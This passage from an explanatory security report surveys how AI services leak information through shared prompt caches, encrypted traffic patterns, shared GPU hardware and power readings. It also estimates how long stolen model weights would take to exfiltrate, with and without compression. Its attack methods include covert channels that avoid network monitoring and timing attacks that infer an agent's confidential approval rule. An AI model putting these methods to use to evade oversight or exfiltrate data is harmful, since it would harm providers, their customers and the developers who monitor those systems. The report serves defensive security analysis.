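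The audit detected caches at eight providers from response times, and seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. At the other five, it affected Llama models with 8 billion weights. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as their documentation said. The audit found no provider sharing a frontier chat model's cache between unrelated customers, but it tested only the cheapest chat model in each developer's latest range.

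The embedding result still matters for companies that use AI to search their own archives. These systems commonly index documents by running them through an embedding model, so the text at risk could include contracts and internal reports.

At most of the affected services, a single request from the victim left a detectable trace. The signal was fairly stable for prompts of 1,000 tokens or more and weakened towards chance level as prompts got shorter. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional matching token and failed to extract anyone's prompt. They considered the laboratory attacks unlikely to threaten real services at present, partly because those attacks ran without internet delays. There is therefore good evidence that an attacker on a production service could check whether someone had sent a known long text, but little evidence that an attacker could recover an unknown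 one.

Gu and colleagues told the providers what they had found in October 2024 and gave them more than 60 days to respond. At least five made changes, such as turning off sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, which warns customers about a leak but doesn't close it. OpenAI patched its embedding service before the paper came out. Song and colleagues had separately reported a timing difference in GPT-4o mini to OpenAI. They found that the difference was no longer stable by late December, even though OpenAI's API still reported that the cache was working.

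The audit's timings also showed that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small very probably has a "decoder-only" design, in which each token depends only on earlier ones. OpenAI had not published this small piece of algorithmic knowledge. The timings revealed it because prompts with the same opening but different endings can share cache entries only in a decoder-only design. Giving each customer a separate cache would not hide the design, because customers can run the test on their own prompts.

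They also do not protect people who use a model through a third-party app. An app's developer typically sends all its users' requests from one account, so the model provider sees a single customer. Song and colleagues built a document-summarising app this way on DeepSeek's commercial API. An attacker posing as an ordinary user tested 200 known documents, each about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, to find out which ones another user had uploaded. The attack had an average accuracy of 89 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

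This is the most realistic of these cache attacks because DeepSeek's own servers handled the requests, although the researchers also acted as the victim. Gu and colleagues had found no timing signal at DeepSeek with prompts of 5,000 tokens. The documents in this attack were longer, which may explain the different result.

Gateways, companies that pass many customers' requests to model providers, can create the same problem. Promptfoo, which makes security-testing tools for AI, lists a study, *KeyPooling*, that observed cache reuse between customers in five gateway configurations. The configurations deliberately pooled customers, so the study shows that pooling can undo a provider's isolation, but not how many gateways pool customers. A company that runs several AI agents on one account faces a similar risk if the agents work for teams that should not see each other's documents.

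### The price of separate caches

Giving each user a separate cache stops one user from detecting another's prompts. Gu and colleagues expected this to keep many of the speed benefits, because different users seldom send the same long opening. Measurements by Chu and colleagues suggest that how much of the benefit remains depends on what people use the model for. In one collection of long conversations, 31.5 per cent of the cache was reusable within a user's own requests and 9.5 per cent between users. In ShareGPT, another collection of chatbot conversations, 7.1 per cent was reusable within a user's requests and 25.5 per cent between users. In a set of tasks with common instructions, all the reuse was between users.

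Separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9 per cent for a model with 13 billion weights and by 8.3 to 38.9 per cent for one with 70 billion. If the pattern holds for larger models, providers with the most valuable models have the strongest commercial reason to share caches.

Chu and colleagues propose a compromise called SafeKV, which treats every new cache entry as private and shares it only after a check finds nothing sensitive. The check uses simple rules for things like email addresses, a small language model for less obvious personal details, and the main model for doubtful cases. Compared with full isolation, SafeKV cut the additional delay by up to 40.58 per cent and raised the number of requests the system could handle by up to 2.66 times. In more than 94 per cent of probing attempts, on average, the attacker could not reliably tell whether a sensitive prompt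 was in the cache.

However, the checks focus on personal data. A merger agreement with the names removed might pass as harmless, even though a rival bidder would want to know that it is in the cache. SafeKV also monitors how many different users reuse an entry, so that it can make the entry private again if someone seems to be probing it. The paper describes the warning sign as an unusually wide spread of users in one place and an unusually narrow one in another, so it is hard to judge how well the monitor would work against an attacker with many accounts.

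A provider could also keep the shared cache and delay fast replies to make them look like slow ones. Chu and colleagues object that the normal wait varies widely, so the delay would have to match some of the slowest replies. Caching can shorten the wait by up to 73 per cent, and users would lose most of that. The provider would still save computing time, as Gu and colleagues point out, so the delay would mainly hurt customers.

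Song and colleagues simulated a change with less overhead, in which requests can share cache entries only in groups of several tokens. The attacker then has to guess the whole group at once. With groups of four, the share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5 to 49 per cent, and the number of queries per token rose from 215 to 471. This would slow down guessing, but it would not slow down an attacker who already has the document and wants to know whether anyone else sent it. For semantic caches, the team replaced names and other personal details with placeholders before looking for a match, which added about 6 milliseconds to a reply that took 140.

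### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending the text as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, adds only a fixed amount to the size of each message. If a service sends every token separately, "tax" and "bankruptcy" produce messages of different sizes, and an observer can work out the length of each token.

The timing of a response also gives clues about its text. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. More of the guesses are right when the text is predictable, so it arrives in larger bursts.

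Two studies collected in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) exploit such patterns. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* identified the topic of a conversation with more than 90 per cent precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, it could only distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* tested an attack that identifies which of 50 known prompts a user has sent. Random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time. With fairly predictable replies, the attack was right between 77.6 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the method of speculative decoding. With more random replies, the lowest figure fell to 24 per cent. The study also extracted text from a confidential collection of documents that the software used to guess upcoming words, at more than 25 tokens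 a second. At that rate, a three-kilobyte page would take about half a minute. The tests covered research prototypes and widely used serving software, but not a commercial chatbot.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) addresses the narrower question of whether an observer can tell that a conversation is about a particular topic. The observer doesn't need an account or the exact words of the prompt, but has to choose the topic in advance and train a classifier on traffic from the same model.

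McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested 28 models on commercial services. They sent each model 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the size and timing of the encrypted replies, and kept back 20 of the phrasings for testing. They gave each classifier a single score based on how many money-laundering conversations it found and how many false alarms it raised. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent, and random guessing scores about 50.

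Twelve of the 28 models scored above 98 per cent in the paper's table of results (17 according to its text). Claude 3 Haiku scored 91.2 per cent, three Gemini models between 81.9 and 84 per cent, and Amazon's Nova Lite 71.2 per cent, the lowest. Some of these services already sent several tokens at a time, which hides the length of each one, but this did not reliably protect users. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models sent an average of 4.4 tokens per message and still scored at least 99 per cent.

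An internet provider or intelligence agency would have a harder job, because very few real conversations are about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected how well a classifier would perform with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, the classifier could find 20 per cent of the money laundering conversations without any false alarms, according to their projection.

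A single false alarm can change that projection sharply. For four of the 17 models, precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic) falls from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the classifier has to find half of the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce that drop. At that rate, 10,000 background conversations would produce 4.27 false alarms for every 0.5 correct detections, giving a precision of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5 per cent. The perfect scores therefore seem to depend on finding no false alarms among a few thousand conversations, which is too few to show that the true false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000.

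McDonald and Bar Or also urge caution about the projection, but they expect a real attacker to do better in some respects. Their classifiers improved with more training data, and an observer who can follow one person over several conversations doesn't have to rely on a single match.

They tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which was both easy to attack and unusually hard to protect:

| Fix | Classifier's score before | Score after | Cost |
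|---|---|---|---|
| Add filler of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some additional data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small bursts |
| Mix in dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic, but no delay |

For most of the other models tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. The researchers also judged that random filler probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, even though the score stays above 90 per cent. At a ratio of 10,000 to one, a small rise in false alarms is enough to make them outnumber the real matches.

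McDonald and Bar Or began reporting the problem to providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. The published scores for the 28 models predate the fixes.

The experiments used single questions, and McDonald and Bar Or expect longer conversations to reveal more. If so, AI agents may be easier to monitor than people, since an agent can call a model dozens of times during one task.

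## Leaks through shared chips, memory and power

An attacker who rents space on the same hardware as a victim can often gather information by running a small program and timing it, without an account with the victim's chatbot or a view of its network traffic. A chip, a memory system or a piece of driver software can handle only a limited amount of work at once, so the attacker's program takes longer when another program is using the same part. Engineers call this contention. The pattern of delays depends on what the other program is doing, so an attacker who has studied similar programs in advance can sometimes recognise the activity from the delays.

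Giving each tenant separate hardware reduces contention, but tenants may still share small components, such as a set of counters or a queue. Several recent attacks exploit such components.

### Memory that nobody cleared

A program can also leave data behind in memory, where the next program can read it without measuring any timing. GPUs have a few megabytes of fast working memory, called local memory, where programs keep numbers they are about to use. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) that some GPUs let one program read what another had left there. It tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google confirmed it in some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs did not have it.

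The company demonstrated the flaw on a chatbot with 7 billion weights, running on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer graphics card. A second user's program could collect about 181 megabytes of leftover data for every question the victim asked. Fragments of the weights revealed which model was running, and because it was an open model, the attacker could download the full weights. The program then looked for the roughly 4-kilobyte list of numbers that goes into the model's last layer. With that list and the last layer's weights, the attacker could work out the next word of the reply. The recovered replies had some missing, repeated and wrong words but were easy to follow.

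The attack would fail at that last step against a closed model, because the attacker would not have the weights. Trail of Bits estimated that an attacker could recover only about 80 megabytes of weights from the leftover data each time the model ran. That is less than 2 per cent of the whole model, which takes up more than 4 gigabytes at five bits per weight. The team had also replaced one of the chatbot's calculation routines with its own version to make the demonstration work.

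Clearing the memory after use fixes the flaw. By January 2024 Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had fixed at least some of their products, while AMD was still looking into solutions. It would be hard to tell whether anyone had exploited the flaw, because the affected GPUs neither checked nor logged such reads.

### Taking turns on one GPU

Clearing the memory doesn't stop information from leaking through timing. When several users run programs on one NVIDIA GPU, the GPU by default gives each program a short turn, called a time slice, before switching to the next. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Kim, Lim and colleagues used these turns to monitor another user's program. Their own program counts in a loop. If it doesn't finish within its turn, it waits for the other program's turn to end, and the extra time shows how long that turn lasted. Repeated measurements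 show how the other program uses the GPU.

The team used this to work out which of 20 image-recognition models a neighbour was training. The attack's F1 score averaged 94.4 per cent over three generations of GPU. F1 combines the share of cases an attack finds with the share of its answers that are right. The attack worked about equally well when the neighbour trained on different images. The score fell to 85.87 per cent with a fixed number of other programs running in the background, and to as low as 50.16 per cent when that number kept changing. Even the lowest score is much better than guessing among 20 models, but a busy cloud GPU would probably be closer to the noisy tests than to the quiet ones.

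The attack can only identify models from a known set. A spy might use it to learn that a company is training a well-known design, but could not use it to identify a new and secret architecture.

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same timing tool to find out whether an AI agent must ask its user before consequential actions, such as deleting files. Operators may set this rule in the agent's system prompt and keep it confidential. An attacker who learned the rule could look for agents that act without asking.

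The rule leaks because the model in the study, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. A rule at the start of the prompt influences which experts the model chooses for the text that follows, even if that text is the same under every rule. The serving software ran each expert as a separate piece of work, so the time taken depended on which experts the model chose.

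On an A100 GPU, the attack identified the rule with a balanced accuracy of 94.17 per cent in its main test. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for the two rules, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The attack still reached 88.82 per cent on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both rules, so the decisions alone could not have shown which rule it was using.

Fu and colleagues gave their attacker many advantages. It knew both candidate rules, the exact task and the order of the requests, and had already run the same model under each rule on the same GPU. Nobody else was using that part of the GPU. The measurements also slowed the victim from a median of 2.5 seconds per request to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. Measuring less often reduced the delay to 3.8 seconds but lowered accuracy to 62.5 per cent.

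An operator can stop this attack by keeping strangers' programs off the agent's GPU, or at least out of its MIG partition. A timing program in a neighbouring partition detected nothing. Serving software that merges the experts' work into a fixed sequence may help too. In the researchers' test, vLLM, a widely used serving program, carried out the same 216 operations at each of 360 steps. But they examined only the stage in which the model writes its reply, whereas the attack timed the model reading the prompt.

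They also moved the rule from the prompt to separate software, which applied it after the model had proposed an action. Accuracy fell from 95.83 to 37.5 per cent, counting cases with no answer as errors. In this test, the software was given the type of action proposed and whether the user had authorised it. An agent with access to email and the web would have to work these out for itself, which is much harder.

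### Partitions with shared parts

A MIG partition has its own computing units, memory and section of the L2 cache, a fast memory that otherwise serves the whole chip. This separation stopped the time-slice attack, but *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, also for USENIX Security 2026, reports a leak between partitions.

The leak comes from memory barriers, commands that keep a program's memory operations in the right order. A barrier in one partition slows certain memory reads in the others by less than 1 per cent. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs issue barriers every time a program starts a new piece of work, which language models do constantly. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, did so about 19,000 times in a single run. A program in another partition can therefore follow the rhythm of the model's calculations by timing its own memory reads.

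That rhythm revealed, with an F1 score of 94.28 per cent, which of 20 language models was running. For GPT-Neo replies of 30 to 100 tokens, it also revealed the exact length 97.4 per cent of the time. Prompt lengths were harder to infer for some models, because those models process prompts too quickly to leave much of a trace. Two cooperating programs in different partitions could use the barriers as a covert channel with a capacity of 1,570 bits per second.

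The covert channel also worked on the older A100 and A30, but the attacks on unsuspecting neighbours did not, because starting a new piece of work on those chips does not trigger barriers. The newer version of MIG is the one NVIDIA designed to work with confidential computing, but the driver for using the two together was not yet available, so Gu and colleagues could not test whether the combination leaks.

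The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA in June 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked them to delay publication by three months. The results were the same across driver versions from August 2024 to July 2025. A tenant could hide its activity by renting a second partition and issuing random barriers from it, but it would have to pay for both partitions. Adding barriers to the main program instead may slow it down badly.

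*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) identifies two more shared parts in NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a processor and a GPU. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, which is useful when a KV cache has outgrown the GPU's own memory. The hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of the processor's memory. After 256 reads, the driver (the software that controls the GPU) moves the data into the GPU's faster memory.

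MIG doesn't divide the counters between tenants, and the whole GPU has only 256 of them, in eight groups of 32. A tenant that reads from enough different regions can push a neighbour's counter out of its group, so the neighbour's count has to restart. The neighbour's data then stays in the slower memory for longer, which the neighbour can detect by timing its own reads.

The tenants also share the driver, even though they work in separate partitions and containers. The driver handles requests to move data one at a time and sometimes has to wait for other memory operations to finish, so one tenant's activity can delay another's data transfers.

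Both shared parts can serve as covert channels between partitions. The counters carried about 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. When the sender and receiver used two groups at once, the speed rose to about 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5 per cent. The driver carried about 8,100 bits per second with 4 per cent errors, but only in about half of the runs, because the researchers had little control over how busy the driver was.

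The delays in the driver also leaked information about tenants who were not cooperating. An attacker could use them to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with up to 94 per cent accuracy. Nazaraliyev and colleagues then trained their classifier on a machine at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on a machine with different software versions at the cloud company Lambda. Accuracy fell to 72 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The attack could also tell 25 ordinary processor benchmarks apart with up to 89 per cent accuracy, so a tenant can reveal what it is running without using the GPU.

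For one model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, the attack estimated the combined length of the prompt and reply with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The paper's summary describes this as an estimate of prompt length, but an observer could not tell how much of the total was the prompt. The test used 20 prompts, which the model handled one at a time.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue, according to Nazaraliyev and colleagues. It said that the leak was coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the fast connection between chips. The researchers answered that their attack does not need the victim and the attacker to share a physical NVLink connection, and that in systems with several GH200s, tenants could still affect one another through the driver.

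NVIDIA is right that the information about uncooperative tenants is coarse: a model's name from a known list and an approximate length. But the covert channels can carry any text the sender chooses, at a page of English every three seconds. The researchers acted as both tenants themselves, and neither they nor NVIDIA have established how often cloud companies rent partitions of a single GH200 to customers who don't trust each other.

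A lasting fix would give each partition its own counters and stop tenants from delaying one another in the driver. The counters are hardware, so dividing them may require a new chip. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software gives each tenant a separate driver, but it does not yet support the Arm processor in the GH200. Even with separate drivers, tenants might still delay one another in the software that manages them.

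### Separate GPUs in one server

Tenants can avoid most of these leaks by each taking a whole GPU, but their GPUs may still share a server and its memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that one tenant's GPU can detect the activity of another's through that memory.

When a GPU reads or writes server memory, a unit called the IOMMU translates the addresses and checks that the GPU has permission to use them. It looks them up in tables that are also in server memory. A victim that writes to many different places causes many look-ups, which compete with the attacker's reads for the memory controller, the circuit that handles all traffic to that memory.

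How widely the victim spreads its data across memory affects the attacker's reads more than how much data it moves. At the same 4 gigabytes per second, writing across a large region slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writing across a small one caused no such delay. Switching off the IOMMU's address translation removed the effect, and switching it back on restored it. On a server with two memory controllers, a victim using the same controller as the attacker added 336 nanoseconds to each read, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds when the victim used the other controller.

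This is a slow covert channel. Two cooperating programs sent 512 bits at 20 bits per second without an error, and repeat tests at that speed had error rates of 1 to 2 per cent. At 100 bits per second, the error rate was about 9 per cent.

The same delays last as long as the model is writing its reply, so they also show how long the reply is. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means the attack put every reply in the right order. Song and colleagues found similar results for five models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, but they had set the length of each reply themselves. When a model stopped on its own, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. For most models, the attack was also no better than a simple measure of how busy the victim was at sorting replies into short, medium and long.

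Reply length can in turn reveal a refusal, if the model's refusals are shorter than its answers. The best result was a balanced accuracy of 0.955, on 44 prompts to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights. On a version with 14 billion weights, two runs scored 0.65 and 0.82, and a third failed. The attack was unreliable on a Llama model. It detected no refusals on a Mistral model, which refused 2 of 22 prompts and answered the others at full length.

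The good results for reply length come only from runs in which the attack could detect where one request ended and the next began. On the larger models, it did so in six of nine runs. Requests had to be at least a couple of seconds apart, and the attack could not separate requests that the victim handled at the same time. The server's memory also had to be busy, although an attacker could create that load.

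The attack failed altogether on a realistic serving system. The team ran a model with 7 billion weights on vLLM with LMCache, which moves KV caches into server memory. Across four configurations, the attacker scored between 0.495 and 0.497 at telling activity from idleness, where 0.5 is guessing. Traffic in one configuration peaked at 8.47 gigabytes per second, enough to leak if it had been steady. But LMCache sends data in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, with almost no traffic between them.

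The models that did leak kept part of their weights in server memory because the operator had given them too little GPU memory, and they wrote to server memory almost continuously. The researchers estimate that the attack needs memory traffic averaging at least 2 gigabytes per second, but they base this on a single series of measurements. They also ran the vLLM test on a different machine from the successful attacks, so bursty memory traffic is a likely but unproven explanation for the failure.

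Operators can prevent the leak by assigning tenants who don't trust each other to different memory controllers. A tenant can also hide its activity by always using the same amount of memory. When the victim kept 256 megabytes in constant use, the balanced accuracy of an attacker that had retrained against this defence fell from 0.96 to 0.47. The study doesn't measure how much either defence would slow a working service.

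### Power and electromagnetic emissions

A GPU's partitions share one power supply, and NVIDIA's management software reports the power draw of the whole device. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary user with one small partition of an A100 could read this total. Some of the researchers also worked on *PolicySniff*.

Researchers used the whole device's power draw to estimate a user's age. Some newer models compress part of a conversation into a fixed set of numbers, called a recurrent state, instead of storing a KV cache entry for every token. The state depends on everything the user has said, and in a mixture-of-experts model it can affect which experts handle later text. The researchers added the same harmless text to conversations with different private histories. The amount of work this text added varied with the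 history, and they could tell from the power readings when the GPU had finished.

The attack's estimates of 60 fictional users' ages were wrong by an average of 9.64 years. Guessing the median age for everyone would have been wrong by an average of 11.33 years, so the attack revealed only a little about age. Each estimate took more than five minutes of repeated requests, and the service had to let the attacker add text to the victim's conversation, which few real services would allow.

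Two cooperating programs can use the same power readings to pass data between partitions. In one *PolicySniff* experiment, a program in one partition sent a message by alternating between heavy work and idleness in half-second steps, and another user's program in the next partition read it from the device's power draw. All 25,920 bits arrived correctly, at no more than two bits per second.

Operators can close this route by hiding power readings from tenants. Fu and colleagues report that NVIDIA recommended switching off such readings for MIG and confidential computing after an earlier attack, Energon. That attack used power and temperature readings to identify a language model's family and some of its design settings.

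Someone with physical access can measure power far more precisely. The researchers attached measuring equipment to a programmable test chip performing one small part of a model's calculation. For 47 of 64 fictional users, they could tell from the power traces which of four private facts was in the user's history. Guessing would have been right for about 16. The chip did the same sequence of operations every time, so only the numbers it was processing could have revealed the fact. But the chip ran at 10 megahertz, far slower than a data-centre GPU, and repeated each calculation many times.

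Chips also give off electromagnetic signals as they work. Fu and colleagues cite an attack called CSI NN, which used these signals to recover information about how a device implements a neural network. The attacker generally needs a probe close to the chip, so this method suits a technician or a supplier who can tamper with the server. It would be much harder for a colocation neighbour, whose rack may be several metres away and surrounded by other machines.

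### The distance to frontier models

These experiments are a long way from an attack on a frontier model. The largest language model that an attacker observed running had 30 billion weights, while a frontier model may have a trillion or more. Frontier developers also usually reserve whole accelerators, so attacks that depend on time slices or MIG partitions would not reach their largest models. The cross-GPU attack could in principle reach a model on reserved GPUs, but only if somebody else is using other GPUs in the same server. It also worked only on models that keep part of their weights in server memory. A large service is more likely to keep its KV caches there instead, and the attack failed on the vLLM system, which did this.

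Frontier services also process many users' requests together. The tests that measured reply lengths ran one request at a time or a fixed number, so how long the work took could be matched to a particular reply. When dozens of requests in a batch start and finish at different times, an observer might still see how busy the service is, but would struggle to pick out one person's conversation.

The risk is greater for a company that runs a small open model on a rented fraction of a GPU. Frontier developers may also run smaller models on part of a GPU, for example to filter requests, and may run several internal projects on the same machines.

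The size of the model makes no difference to a covert channel, but the speeds of these channels differ enormously:

| What the two programs share | Hardware | Speed (bits per second) | Time to send a three-kilobyte page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access counters, across MIG partitions | GH200 | 8,500 | 3 seconds |
| Driver, across MIG partitions | GH200 | 8,100 | 3 seconds |
| Memory barriers, across MIG partitions | H100 | 1,570 | 15 seconds |
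| Memory controller, between separate GPUs | RTX PRO Blackwell GPUs | 20 | 20 minutes |
| Power supply, across MIG partitions | A100 | 2 at most | More than 3 hours |

None of these studies recovered a model's weights from a data-centre accelerator. LeftoverLocals came closest, recovering fragments of an open model from a consumer card. The timing attacks mostly reveal when a model is running and for how long, and very little about the value of any particular weight. A covert channel could carry weights if a malicious program already had access to them, but even the fastest would be far too slow to transfer a terabyte.

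A slow channel is more dangerous when a small secret protects a large one, such as a 256-bit key that a developer may use to encrypt its stored weights. At 20 bits per second, a malicious program that could read the key would need about 13 seconds to pass it to a neighbour, without sending anything over the network that the developer monitors. The thief would still need to obtain the encrypted files another way.

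## How much must leak before a model can be copied

The time it takes to copy a model is the size of its weights divided by the rate at which they leak. The covert channel that Nazaraliyev and colleagues built through the driver of NVIDIA's GH200 carried about 8,100 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) would take about 988 million seconds, or about 31 years, to leak.

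In practice it would take longer, because about 4 per cent of the bits arrived wrong and the sender would have to include extra data to correct them. Information theory shows that if a fraction p of the bits flips at random, each bit sent can carry at most 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of reliable information. For p = 0.04 that is about 0.76, which stretches the 31 years to at least about 41. The fastest channel in the same study, at 15,500 bits per second with 5 per cent errors, would take at least about 23 years with error correction.

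The table compares covert channels with ordinary network connections, leaving out error correction.

| Rate (bits per second) | Example | One terabyte | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Covert channel between separate GPUs | 12,700 years | 13 seconds |
| 8,100 | Covert channel through the GH200's driver | 31 years | 0.03 seconds |
| 1 million | A slow internet connection | 93 days | Under a millisecond |
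| 1 billion | A basic server connection | 2.2 hours | Under a millisecond |
| 10 billion | A faster server connection | 13 minutes | Under a millisecond |

The covert-channel speeds are what researchers achieved in experiments, and faster channels may be possible. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) describes a channel between two programs on one GPU. Its usable speed rose with each of three generations of NVIDIA chip, partly because newer chips have more processing units that can signal at once (80 on the V100, 108 on the A100 and 132 on the H100). But a channel would need to carry about 3 million bits per second to move a terabyte in a month, nearly 400 times what the GH200's driver carried.

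An attacker could also split the weights between many channels. A thousand pairs of programs, each sending a different part at 8,100 bits per second, would finish in about 11 days. Each pair would need one program that can read the weights and another on the same GPU to receive them, but frontier developers usually keep other tenants off their accelerators. An attacker with programs on that many of a developer's machines could probably find a faster way to get the weights out.

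All these figures assume that a program is deliberately sending the weights. A side channel has no such sender, so it yields much less. For example, working out which of 20 known models a neighbour is running reveals at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. Repeating the measurement makes the answer more certain but can't raise that limit, so even a patient attacker would not end up with the weights.

Keys and passwords are small enough to leak through even the slowest channel in the table. At the error rates that Song and colleagues measured, about three to five bits of a 256-bit key would arrive wrong. Sending the key five times to correct these errors would still take the program only about a minute.

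A thief who steals the encryption key still has to copy roughly the same amount of data, because an encrypted file is about as large as the original. But the key makes encrypted copies in storage systems and backups usable, so the thief can take whichever copy is least well guarded. Without the key, the thief has to reach a machine that is running the model. Either way, stealing the weights within days or weeks requires access to a machine that holds them and a fast way to get a terabyte out.

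### Limits on outgoing data

A server's normal connection may be fast enough to send a terabyte in minutes or hours. Its users need much less data than that, because text takes up little space. A developer can therefore cap how much data each server can send. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea to Greenblatt (2024), who also suggested compressing the replies so that the cap could be even lower.

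The cap on outgoing data has to apply to small groups of machines. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A service with 100 million daily users sends out 3 terabytes a day, so a cap on the whole service would let a terabyte through in eight hours. But if 1,000 servers share the work equally, each needs to send only 3 gigabytes a day. If each server were capped at that amount, a single compromised server would need about 11 months to send a terabyte, even if it used its entire allowance for stolen data.

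Limits are harder to set for services that produce images, audio or video. By the paper's estimates, one image a day multiplies a user's traffic by about 50, and half an hour of video a day by tens of thousands. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from the ones that send finished media to users, so that the first group would need to send only text.

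Training sites are a harder case, because developers that train one model across several data centres need very fast links between them. A newly finished model must also be copied to every site that will serve it. The developer can't limit those links to the speed a chat service needs, so it has to control where they lead and who can use them. Network limits also don't stop an insider from carrying out a terabyte on a portable drive.

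### How much compression helps a thief

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, typically to a half or a quarter of their original size. They can't go much further because the compressed model must still answer quickly and accurately. A thief doesn't need to run the model in its compressed form, so Brown and colleagues compressed the weights much further, then repaired some of the damage with more training.

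They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, reducing it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which made it about 14 times smaller. The repair took a billion tokens of training, roughly 0.01 per cent of what the original model's developer had used. The model then scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly below the original's 56.5 per cent. At 0.58 bits per weight, the score fell to 48.4 per cent.

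The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5 per cent to 65.5 per cent at about 3 bits per weight, 61.2 per cent at 2.26 and 48.5 per cent at 1.5. An existing compression method did about as well at the two milder settings. The researchers gave this model only a twentieth as much repair training, so more training might have recovered more of its ability.

The paper's summary claims compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", which is much more than these scores support. The evidence for the upper end comes from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Its weights still closely matched the originals when compressed to 0.1 bits each, and larger models generally seemed easier to compress. However, the researchers did not fully evaluate what the compressed Llama model could do. MMLU is also a poor guide to performance on the long coding and reasoning tasks that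 make frontier models valuable.

Compression would save less on the terabyte model in these examples, because it already uses only 8 bits per weight. At 1.15 bits per weight, it would shrink to about 144 gigabytes, which the GH200 channel would still need four and a half years to send. At 0.1 bits, it would shrink to 12.5 gigabytes, which would take about five months. If a model compressed that far could be repaired, covert channels would become a slow but conceivable way to steal weights.

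Brown and colleagues also modelled a theft over a network with strict limits on outgoing data. The attacker already controls a server with unencrypted weights but can use only a small share of the service's normal traffic. The model has 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes, which the attacker could compress 32-fold. Under the assumptions most favourable to the attacker, stealing the weights through a text-only service would take about 16 years without compression and six months with it. If users also receive an image a day, those times fall to about four months and less than four days.

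A shorter transfer leaves the defender less time to notice. The paper assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, so the chance of finishing undetected is 0.999 raised to the number of days. For the text-only service, compression raises that chance from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If the chance of detection were 1 per cent each day, the chance of finishing the six-month compressed transfer undetected would be only about 15 per cent.

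The estimate is generous to the attacker in some ways. It uses 32-fold compression, which is more than the researchers achieved without a substantial loss of ability. They also acknowledge that sending more data might make detection more likely, and that somebody could notice the computing work needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers.

The paper tests three defences that change the weights themselves. One uses extra training to make the weights harder to compress, but it raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 per cent. Another rearranges the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found how to undo the rearrangement for one layer, but recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder.

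They prefer the third defence, a watermark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. However, the repair after compression used up to a billion tokens, and the researchers did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. A watermark can't prevent a theft, but it can help a developer recognise its model if the stolen copy turns up and find out which site lost it.

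### Parts of a model and the knowledge behind it

An attacker can recover some weights without entering the data centre. Brown and colleagues cite two examples. Tramèr and colleagues (2016) used an API to extract the exact weights of a logistic classifier, a very simple model. Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the exact final layer of a language model.

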